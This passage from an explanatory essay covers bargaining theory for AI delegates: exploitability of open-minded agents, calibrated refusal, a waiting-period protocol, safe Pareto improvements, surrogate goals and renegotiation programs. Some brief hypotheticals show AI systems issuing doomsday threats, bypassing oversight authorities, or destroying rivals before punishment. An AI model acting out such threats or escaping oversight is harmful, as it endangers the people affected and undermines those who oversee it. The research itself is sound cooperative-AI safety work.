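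The result depends heavily on the revised prior, and there is no accepted way to set it. One popular rule, reverse Bayesianism, keeps the old possibilities in the same proportions. If a buyer thought low-cost suppliers were three times as common as high-cost ones, and now gives a 20 percent probability to a new kind of supplier, the others get 60 and 20 percent. But the rule doesn't determine how much probability the new kind should get. Philosophers including Anna Mahtani, Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson have argued that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones, so the proportions should sometimes change. Macé and colleagues suggest that Alice might consider what kinds of evolutionary process produce the agents she could meet. They would also let an agent revise its prior when it discovers a better principle for setting priors, though they aren't sure that good principles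 exist.

### Two open-minded versions

An open-minded Alice has a weakness. Suppose she would give unconditional darers a prior of one half as soon as she thought of them. A predictor that reacts to her policy can foresee this, so it dares. She then thinks of unconditional darers and swerves, getting −1 against a predictor that would have swerved if she had been closed-minded.

Macé and colleagues call an agent exploitable if an adversary does best by making it aware of something, and the agent then gets less from that adversary than its old policy would have got. They define one version of open-mindedness in which the agent always follows the best policy under the revised prior, even though this sometimes makes it exploitable. In a second version, the agent revises its policy only if doing so wouldn't make it exploitable, and otherwise keeps to what it would have accepted before.

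| Alice's approach | If unconditional darers should have had a prior of 5% | If they should have had a prior of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Closed-minded | Dares, worth −0.5 | Dares, worth −5 |
| Open-minded, best by the revised prior | Dares, worth −0.5 | Swerves, worth −1 |
| Open-minded, never exploitable | Dares, worth −0.5 | Dares, worth −5 |

In the last column, no policy has both properties. Daring regardless is the only policy that a reacting predictor can't exploit, and under Alice's revised prior it is four points worse than swerving. The unexploitable version differs from closed-mindedness in other situations, because it still uses new ideas that no adversary could benefit from suggesting.

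Macé and colleagues prefer the version that can be exploited. If Alice had known about unconditional darers from the start and given them a prior of one half, she would have planned to yield, and a reacting predictor would have taken advantage of that too. Her open mind therefore leaves her no worse off than if she had been fully aware all along, and worse off only than when she was mistaken about whom she might meet.

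This defense works if Alice's revised prior is good, but an adversary may be able to influence that prior. If agents revise their priors whenever they meet behavior they hadn't imagined, each has a reason to commit to something outlandish so that the others will start to take it seriously. That would bring back the race to commit. In principle, one strange act shouldn't much affect what Alice thinks the prior should have been, since the prior concerns what was likely before the act. But it is doubtful that a real agent that had just seen the act could keep it from affecting that judgment.

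### When the counterpart supplies the new idea

In a negotiation, one side often learns of new possibilities from the other. Suppose a supplier explains that a cleanup charge the buyer has never heard of raises the supplier's cost to 85. The buyer's policy covers only costs of 20 and 70, so a closed-minded delegate offers at most 70 and loses a deal that would have gained the buyer 15.

An open-minded delegate asks what its principal would have written if it had known about the charge. Paying 85 gains 15 whenever the charge is genuine, but loses 65 whenever a low-cost supplier falsely claims it. The exception is worthwhile only if genuine cases are more than four times as common as such false claims. The delegate has to estimate how common each is during the talks, largely from what the supplier has told it. The supplier can therefore sway the delegate by argument again, which fixing the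 policy in advance was supposed to prevent.

The supplier also chooses which ideas to mention. It will tell the delegate about cleanup charges but not about a new process that lets some firms make the part for 10. A delegate that gets most of its new ideas from suppliers will mostly learn reasons to pay more, even if everything it hears is true.

How much a new idea should sway an open-minded delegate depends on what happens if the delegate holds firm and the counterpart doesn't give way. Macé and colleagues think a more realistic version of Alice's problem involves a counterpart committed to a standard of fairness the agent has never considered. The two firms with different standards fit this description. The second firm could hold out for $45 million or accept the $30 million that the first firm's standard allows it. The table compares the second firm's position with Alice's and the buyer's,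 when each has just realized that some counterparts never give way.

| Situation | Holding firm, if the counterpart reacts | Holding firm, if it never moves | Yielding | Yield if the share that never moves should have been above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice in Chicken | 0 | −10 | −1 | 10% |
| Second firm ($ million) | 45 | 0 | 30 | 33% |
| Buyer facing a demand of 95 | 80 | 0 | 5 | 94% |

The buyer can safely be open-minded about this kind of idea, because a supplier won't get 95 even if it convinces the buyer that half of all suppliers never move. The second firm is easier to exploit. If the first firm knows that the second firm's delegate will yield once it takes the unfamiliar standard seriously, the first firm has a reason to adopt that standard whether or not it thinks the standard is fair.

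Open-mindedness also affects credibility. Macé and colleagues note that an open-minded agent might choose to become closed-minded if others find a fixed policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. It might also do so to save computing power, or because it feared that new ideas would lead it to beliefs it doesn't now endorse. A supplier can read a list of exceptions, but it can't tell how a delegate will respond to an argument that nobody has made yet. A supplier with a clever new argument might well put its chance of getting 95 above 12 percent, the point at which listening stops being worthwhile.

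A firm that makes many similar purchases can avoid most of this by keeping the delegate closed-minded during each deal. The delegate gives its default response to anything unfamiliar and records the argument, and the principal decides later whether to add an exception. The first supplier to face the cleanup charge then loses its sale, which costs the buyer 15, but later suppliers may not lose theirs. A party to a single, very large negotiation has no later deals in which to use what it has learned, so it has to decide beforehand whether its delegate may act on ideas it first hears from the other side.

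## Ways to reduce the cost of incompatible commitments

A principal can't always prevent its policy from clashing with the counterpart's, but it can add clauses that make a clash less harmful. The delegate might sometimes accept an excessive demand, withdraw its commitment during a waiting period, or switch to a less destructive outcome once the demands turn out to be incompatible. Each clause makes the delegate respond to something a rigid policy would ignore, so the counterpart may be able to exploit it.

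### Refusing with a calibrated probability

Suppose two parties must divide 10, and the delegate considers 5 each fair. If it accepts every demand, the counterpart will ask for nearly everything. If it refuses every demand above 5, it gets nothing whenever the counterpart thinks its own fair share is larger. Yudkowsky proposed a rule between these two, and Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* extends it to threats and commitments. The delegate accepts a demand for *D* with a probability just below 5/*D*. A counterpart that demands 6 then gets slightly less than 6 × 5/6 = 5 on average, so it would have done better to ask for 5.

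| Counterpart demands | Delegate accepts with probability just below | Counterpart's average | Delegate's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Always accepts | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | 83% | Just under 5 | 3.3 |
| 7 | 71% | Just under 5 | 2.1 |
| 9 | 56% | Just under 5 | 0.6 |

A commenter on the post suggested a simpler rule, under which the delegate accepts with a probability equal to the share it is offered. This rule also makes 5 the most profitable demand, but the delegate accepts a demand for 6 only 40 percent of the time. Under the calibrated rule, the delegate accepts about as often as it can without rewarding excessive demands.

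The two firms with different standards of fairness would lose less this way than under graded punishment. The second firm thinks $45 million each is fair, so if the first firm demands $60 million, the second accepts with a probability just below three-quarters (45/60). On average, the first firm gets about $45 million and the second about $22.5 million, instead of $30 million and $15 million.

The rule also makes Alice's choice in Chicken depend less on her prior. Suppose both drivers get 0 for winning, −1 for swerving and −10 for a crash. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves is then worth −0.5 to each. Alice offers the toss, and if the other driver dares instead, she swerves with a probability just below 95 percent. Daring is then worth slightly less than −0.5 to the other driver, so a driver that reacts to her policy accepts the toss.

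| Alice's policy | Against a driver that reacts | Against one that always dares | Average if 5% always dare | Average if 50% always dare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 | −0.5 | −5 |
| Always yield to a dare | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Offer a toss, usually swerve if refused | −0.5 | −1.45 | −0.55 | −0.98 |

The last policy is nearly as good as daring when few drivers always dare, and slightly better than yielding when half of them always dare. Alice therefore loses much less if her prior is wrong.

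The delegate can only use the rule if it knows roughly what a demand is worth to the counterpart. Suppose the buyer considers a price halfway between the supplier's cost and 100 fair. A supplier with a cost of 20 then deserves a gain of 40 but would gain 75 at a price of 95, so the delegate accepts 95 about 53 percent of the time. For a supplier with a cost of 70, it accepts 60 percent of the time. A delegate that can't tell which supplier it faces has to use the lower probability. Samin recommends refusing outright if the delegate knows nothing about the counterpart's payoffs. The rule also depends on what the principal considers fair. A buyer who thinks a low-cost supplier deserves only its cost will always refuse that supplier's demand for 95.

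A refusal has to be final. Otherwise, a counterpart could demand 9 and then ask for 5 if refused, averaging about 7.2 and leaving the delegate with 2.8. But some counterparts have honest reasons to return with a better offer, such as finding that their alternatives were worse than they thought. Commenters pointed out that a delegate can't always distinguish this from a tactic. Samin suggests refusing offers until the counterpart makes its best one, then choosing at random whether to accept, though a delegate may have trouble telling which offer is the best.

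The rule must be as credible as a flat refusal. If the random draw comes out as "refuse", the delegate has to turn down 4 and get nothing. The counterpart can't tell the probability from a single refusal, so it has to be able to inspect the program and its source of random numbers.

DiGiovanni's objection to fair-share policies applies here too, because the rule deters only counterparts that choose their demands in response to it. A counterpart that committed earlier to demanding 6, because it expected a delegate that always gives in, can no longer change course.

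Even then, the rule saves five in six deals when the counterpart demands 6, and five in nine when it demands 9. The delegate responds to the size of a demand, but not to the counterpart's reasons for it. Another commenter worries that in complicated negotiations, where ideas of fairness may differ widely, the delegate could refuse almost as often as one that never gives in. The delegate could revise its idea of fairness after many refusals, but then counterparts might hold out to get that idea changed.

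### A waiting period for withdrawing commitments

A proposal called the boomerang protocol gives parties time to learn of each other's commitments. The parties register their commitments with a shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, which records the time of each commitment.

1. A commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay, and its owner may withdraw it before then. Nobody can shorten the delay.
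2. Each party submits its final decision to keep or withdraw in sealed form, and reveals it only after the delay ends.
3. The party that registered later may make its decision depend on the earlier party's decision. The earlier party can't do the same in return.

Suppose the waiting period is a day. One firm registers a demand for 60 out of 100 at 9:00, and a second firm, which hasn't seen it, registers its own demand for 60 at 9:01. The second firm then submits a sealed decision to withdraw if the first firm keeps its demand. The first firm keeps its demand, so the second withdraws and accepts 40. Without the waiting period, both would have received nothing.

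The waiting period gives firms a new reason to race, since each would like to be the first to prove that it will never withdraw. The fixed delay and sealed decisions are meant to prevent that race. Anyone who learns a party's decision early can also cancel that party's commitment, so a firm can't show its decision to a rival without giving the rival the power to cancel. The system also rejects decisions submitted right after registration, since haste would suggest that the party doesn't intend to withdraw.

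Parties now compete only to register first, and the slower one gets a worse deal instead of no deal. In the earlier game where committed parties demand 90, 64 percent of negotiations fail and each party gets 18 on average. If everyone followed the protocol and the second to register always withdrew, no negotiation would fail. Each party would average 50 if it registered first half the time, though each deal would still split 90 to 10 in favor of whoever registered first.

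A fourth rule lets the parties improve on a hasty outcome. The second party can propose a compromise, and the first can withdraw its commitment on condition that the compromise goes ahead. Because the first party can also reject the compromise and wait for a better one, this stage needs its own deadlines.

The second party may still refuse to withdraw. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk points out that a party might fear being seen as willing to back down, because others could exploit this by demanding more. It may therefore prefer an unconditional commitment, and it can probably make one outside the system. A supplier could sign a contract with a large penalty, as Schelling's house buyer did, or seal its delegate in trusted hardware. It could also announce its decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to submit it in sealed form, without giving anyone the code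 that would prove what it says.

The protocol therefore works best where an authority can hinder or penalize outside commitments. A marketplace could refuse deals from delegates that bypass it, but two powerful AI systems with no authority above them would have less reason to comply. Where the protocol works, a delegate can safely respond to a commitment it would otherwise have wanted to avoid learning about. Only the slower party responds this way, and only if it prefers a poor deal to no deal.

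### Improving every outcome at once

With either of these clauses, one side may have to accept less than it demanded. Safe Pareto improvements instead leave the demands unchanged and make the possible outcomes better for everyone.

Safe Pareto improvements also avoid a difficulty with ordinary compromises. A coin toss is better for both drivers in Chicken than a crash. But Sauerberg and Oesterheld note in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) that neither driver will agree to a toss if each expects the other to swerve. Each also has a reason to claim to expect this, whatever they really believe. A safe Pareto improvement doesn't require the drivers to agree on what would otherwise have happened, because it leaves both at least as well off in every case.

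In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) consider principals who have representatives play a game for them and trust them to play as well as they can. Before the game, the principals can jointly change their instructions, telling the representatives to ignore some actions or to value outcomes differently than the principals do. The aim is for each principal to do at least as well as under the original instructions, without estimating how the representatives would have played.

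This requires assuming that the representatives never choose an action when some other action would be better for them whatever the other side does, and that they play any two games with the same structure in the same way. Oesterheld and Conitzer show that even under specific assumptions of this kind, finding an improvement can be computationally hard (NP-complete).

A simple case is a territorial dispute that would otherwise lead to war. The two sides could instruct their delegates to accept a lottery that gives each side the territory with the probability that it would have won the war. This avoids the fighting without changing either side's chance of getting the territory.

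### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal applies the same idea to threats. An agent starts to care about something that doesn't otherwise matter to it, and responds to threats against that thing as it would to threats against what it really values. Threats that the other side carries out then do much less harm. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, Tobias Baumann named them in a 2017 blog post, and Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

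Suppose an extortionist threatens to destroy equipment worth $50 million to a firm unless the firm pays $10 million. The firm's delegate pays 70 percent of the time, and otherwise the extortionist carries out the threat, which costs the extortionist $2 million. The firm now has the delegate respond the same way to a threat to delete a worthless file, which the extortionist could carry out for only $1 million.

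| Threat against | Firm's average loss | Extortionist's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Equipment | $22 million | $6.4 million |
| Worthless file | $7 million | $6.7 million |

The extortionist prefers to threaten the file, because it gets paid just as often and spends less when it isn't. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026) points out that a surrogate goal, unlike a policy of never giving in, doesn't harm the other side. But it doesn't stop the extortion.

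The extortionist has to believe that the delegate really cares about the file. If it suspects a trick, it will threaten the equipment instead. In that case, Baumann's post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, argues that the result is no worse than if the agent had never adopted the new goal, because the agent still responds to threats against its original goal. A harder problem is that the firm now loses little by refusing, so it may be tempted to have the delegate pay less often. If the extortionist expects this, it has a reason to threaten the equipment again.

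### Programs that renegotiate

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) build safe Pareto improvements into programs that can read each other. Each principal takes the program it would otherwise have submitted, called the default, and wraps it in a renegotiation program.

1. It checks whether the other program can also renegotiate. If not, it runs the default.
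2. If so, it works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
3. If both parties could do better than that, it proposes an improvement. If the other program proposes the same one, both carry it out. Otherwise, both follow their defaults.

In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting. Each insists on its own principal's favorite time, so no meeting happens and both principals get 0. Either favorite time would be worth 3 to the principal who prefers it and 1 to the other, and a third time would be worth 1 to each. If both assistants used renegotiation programs, they could switch to the third time. In a harsher example from the Center on Long-Term Risk, one AI demands half the influence over a successor's values, and another demands 80 percent and would trigger a doomsday device if refused. Neither reduces its demand, but both agree to fight without the device.

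The two programs might still propose different improvements, which would recreate the original disagreement. DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore have each program announce a set of outcomes it would accept. Each set can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, an agreed rule picks an outcome from the overlap. The parties have to use the same rule, but neither has a reason to prefer one rule over another.

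In the earlier game, each party can commit to 60 out of 100 or wait. An outcome is efficient if neither party can do better without the other doing worse, and the least either party can get in an efficient outcome is 40. After a clash, the first party's program can safely accept any outcome that gives the second party exactly 40 and itself at least 40. The second party could have had 40 by waiting, so this fallback gives it no more than conceding would have. If the program also accepted outcomes that gave the second party 50, a party that would have settled for 40 might hold out for more. When both programs follow this rule, the only outcome both accept is 40 each.

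DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a party always expects to do at least as well if it adds such outcomes to its set. If both parties do so, each gets at least its lowest payoff from any efficient outcome, which is what it would get by fully conceding to the other's demands.

The value of this guarantee depends on the game. When both parties demand 60, each gets 40 instead of nothing. For the two firms dividing $90 million, the guarantee ensures that the first gets at least $45 million, because the law stops the second from taking more than that. It ensures nothing for the second. If either party could demand the whole amount, the guarantee would be zero for both. It matters most when a clash would be worse than surrender, as in a war.

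The proof assumes that the parties know all the payoffs, submit their programs independently, and can read exactly how each program would respond to any other. It also assumes that parties renegotiate whenever doing so leaves them no worse off, and that they are certain nobody will punish them for it. In particular, a program that won't renegotiate must respond to a renegotiation program just as it would respond to that program's default.

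The Center on Long-Term Risk questions this last group of assumptions. A counterpart might rely on a crude signal, such as whether a delegate uses safe Pareto improvements at all, and bargain harder against every delegate that does. The Center also says the published method needs reworking because it offers the fallback unconditionally, which gives the other side an incentive to renegotiate more aggressively. Making the offer conditional may fix this, but the Center has yet to confirm it.

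A renegotiation program restores only a little responsiveness. When the defaults clash, it responds to the other side's program, but not to new evidence about costs or fairness.

### Keeping the demands the same

A safe Pareto improvement makes every party at least as well off if they all keep their original strategies. But parties that expect a clash to be less damaging may choose more aggressive strategies from the start, much as insured people may take more risks.

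In the game with demands of 60, let *s* again be the probability that the other party waits. If a clash gives each party 40 instead of nothing, committing is worth 60*s* + 40(1 − *s*) and waiting is worth 50*s* + 40(1 − *s*), so committing is better whenever the other party might wait. If everyone commits, each gets 40. Without this fallback, each got 48 on average if exactly one party in five committed. The fallback leaves the parties worse off because it changes what they demand.

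To prevent this, a counterpart might agree to take part only if the other party meets certain conditions. The Center on Long-Term Risk has identified two possible conditions.

- Participation independence: a party demands what it would have demanded if the counterpart had not taken part.
- Foreknowledge independence: a party demands what it would have demanded if it had known beforehand that the counterpart would not take part.

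A party can meet the first condition but fail the second, for example if it demands 60 whether or not the counterpart takes part, but would have demanded only 50 had it known there would be no fallback. In the model of DiGiovanni and colleagues, the first condition is enough, given their assumptions about beliefs. The Center on Long-Term Risk regards it as an open question whether counterparts would also insist on the second.

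The second condition would be hard to verify because it concerns what the principal would have done with different beliefs, which may not be clear from the delegate's code. A principal could instead give an AI delegate a surrogate goal and then let it make all the bargaining decisions. The delegate would care about the surrogate threats, so it would have less reason to inflate its demands. The counterpart might only need to check that the delegate's goal had changed. The principal probably has to make this change before any other bargaining commitments, so timing is again a concern.

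### Promises that can be checked afterwards

Some safe Pareto improvements don't require anyone to read the other side's code. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) study commitments that the parties can check afterwards by watching what happens. One kind, disarmament, is a promise not to take certain actions. In another, a token game, the parties announce moves that have no effect by themselves, after agreeing what they will do for each combination of moves. A third kind depends on how the parties would have played by default, so they need a credible way to reveal that. How hard it is to find an improvement varies, and the paper proves that some versions of the problem are computationally hard.

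Checking afterwards whether a promise was kept is enough only if breaking it is impossible or would leave the one who breaks it worse off. A court could enforce a contract between two firms, but one AI system might destroy the other before anyone could punish it.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld's later paper gives an example of a token game that also involves payments. Two drivers play Chicken, and the second has an extra option, to concede, which gives the pair a higher total payoff than any other outcome. The second driver would never concede on their own because swerving is always better for that driver. In the token game, the drivers announce "dare" or "swerve" and then carry out an agreed combination of real moves and payments.

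| Announcements | Original payoffs | Payoffs in the token game |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each payoff in the token game is half the original plus 2.5. This doesn't change how attractive daring is relative to swerving, so the drivers should announce the moves they would otherwise have made. The fallback of 40, by contrast, makes daring more attractive.

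This kind of token game can't improve the division of 100, because every deal already uses the full amount. The payoffs from deals therefore have to stay as they are, and a clash must still give each party nothing if the options are to keep their relative attractions. Sauerberg and Oesterheld solve this by bringing in an outside investor, who pays in advance for the right to receive the entire 100 if the announced demands clash. When they do, the parties make a deal anyway and give the 100 to the investor. Each party still gets nothing from a clash, apart from its share of the price the investor paid.

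If one party in five commits to 60, demands clash 4 percent of the time, so the right is worth 4 on average. Selling it at that price raises each party's average from 48 to 50. If committed parties demand 90 and clash 64 percent of the time, the price is 64, and the average rises from 18 to 50. Each party still loses as much in a clash as it did before, so the sale gives nobody a reason to demand more.

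The investor must be unable to influence the talks, and the parties must not learn anything about each other's plans from the price. The parties also must not make any other commitments before the sale, because they could use them to raise the price by making a clash more likely. Two principals that have already sealed their delegates can therefore no longer use this method.
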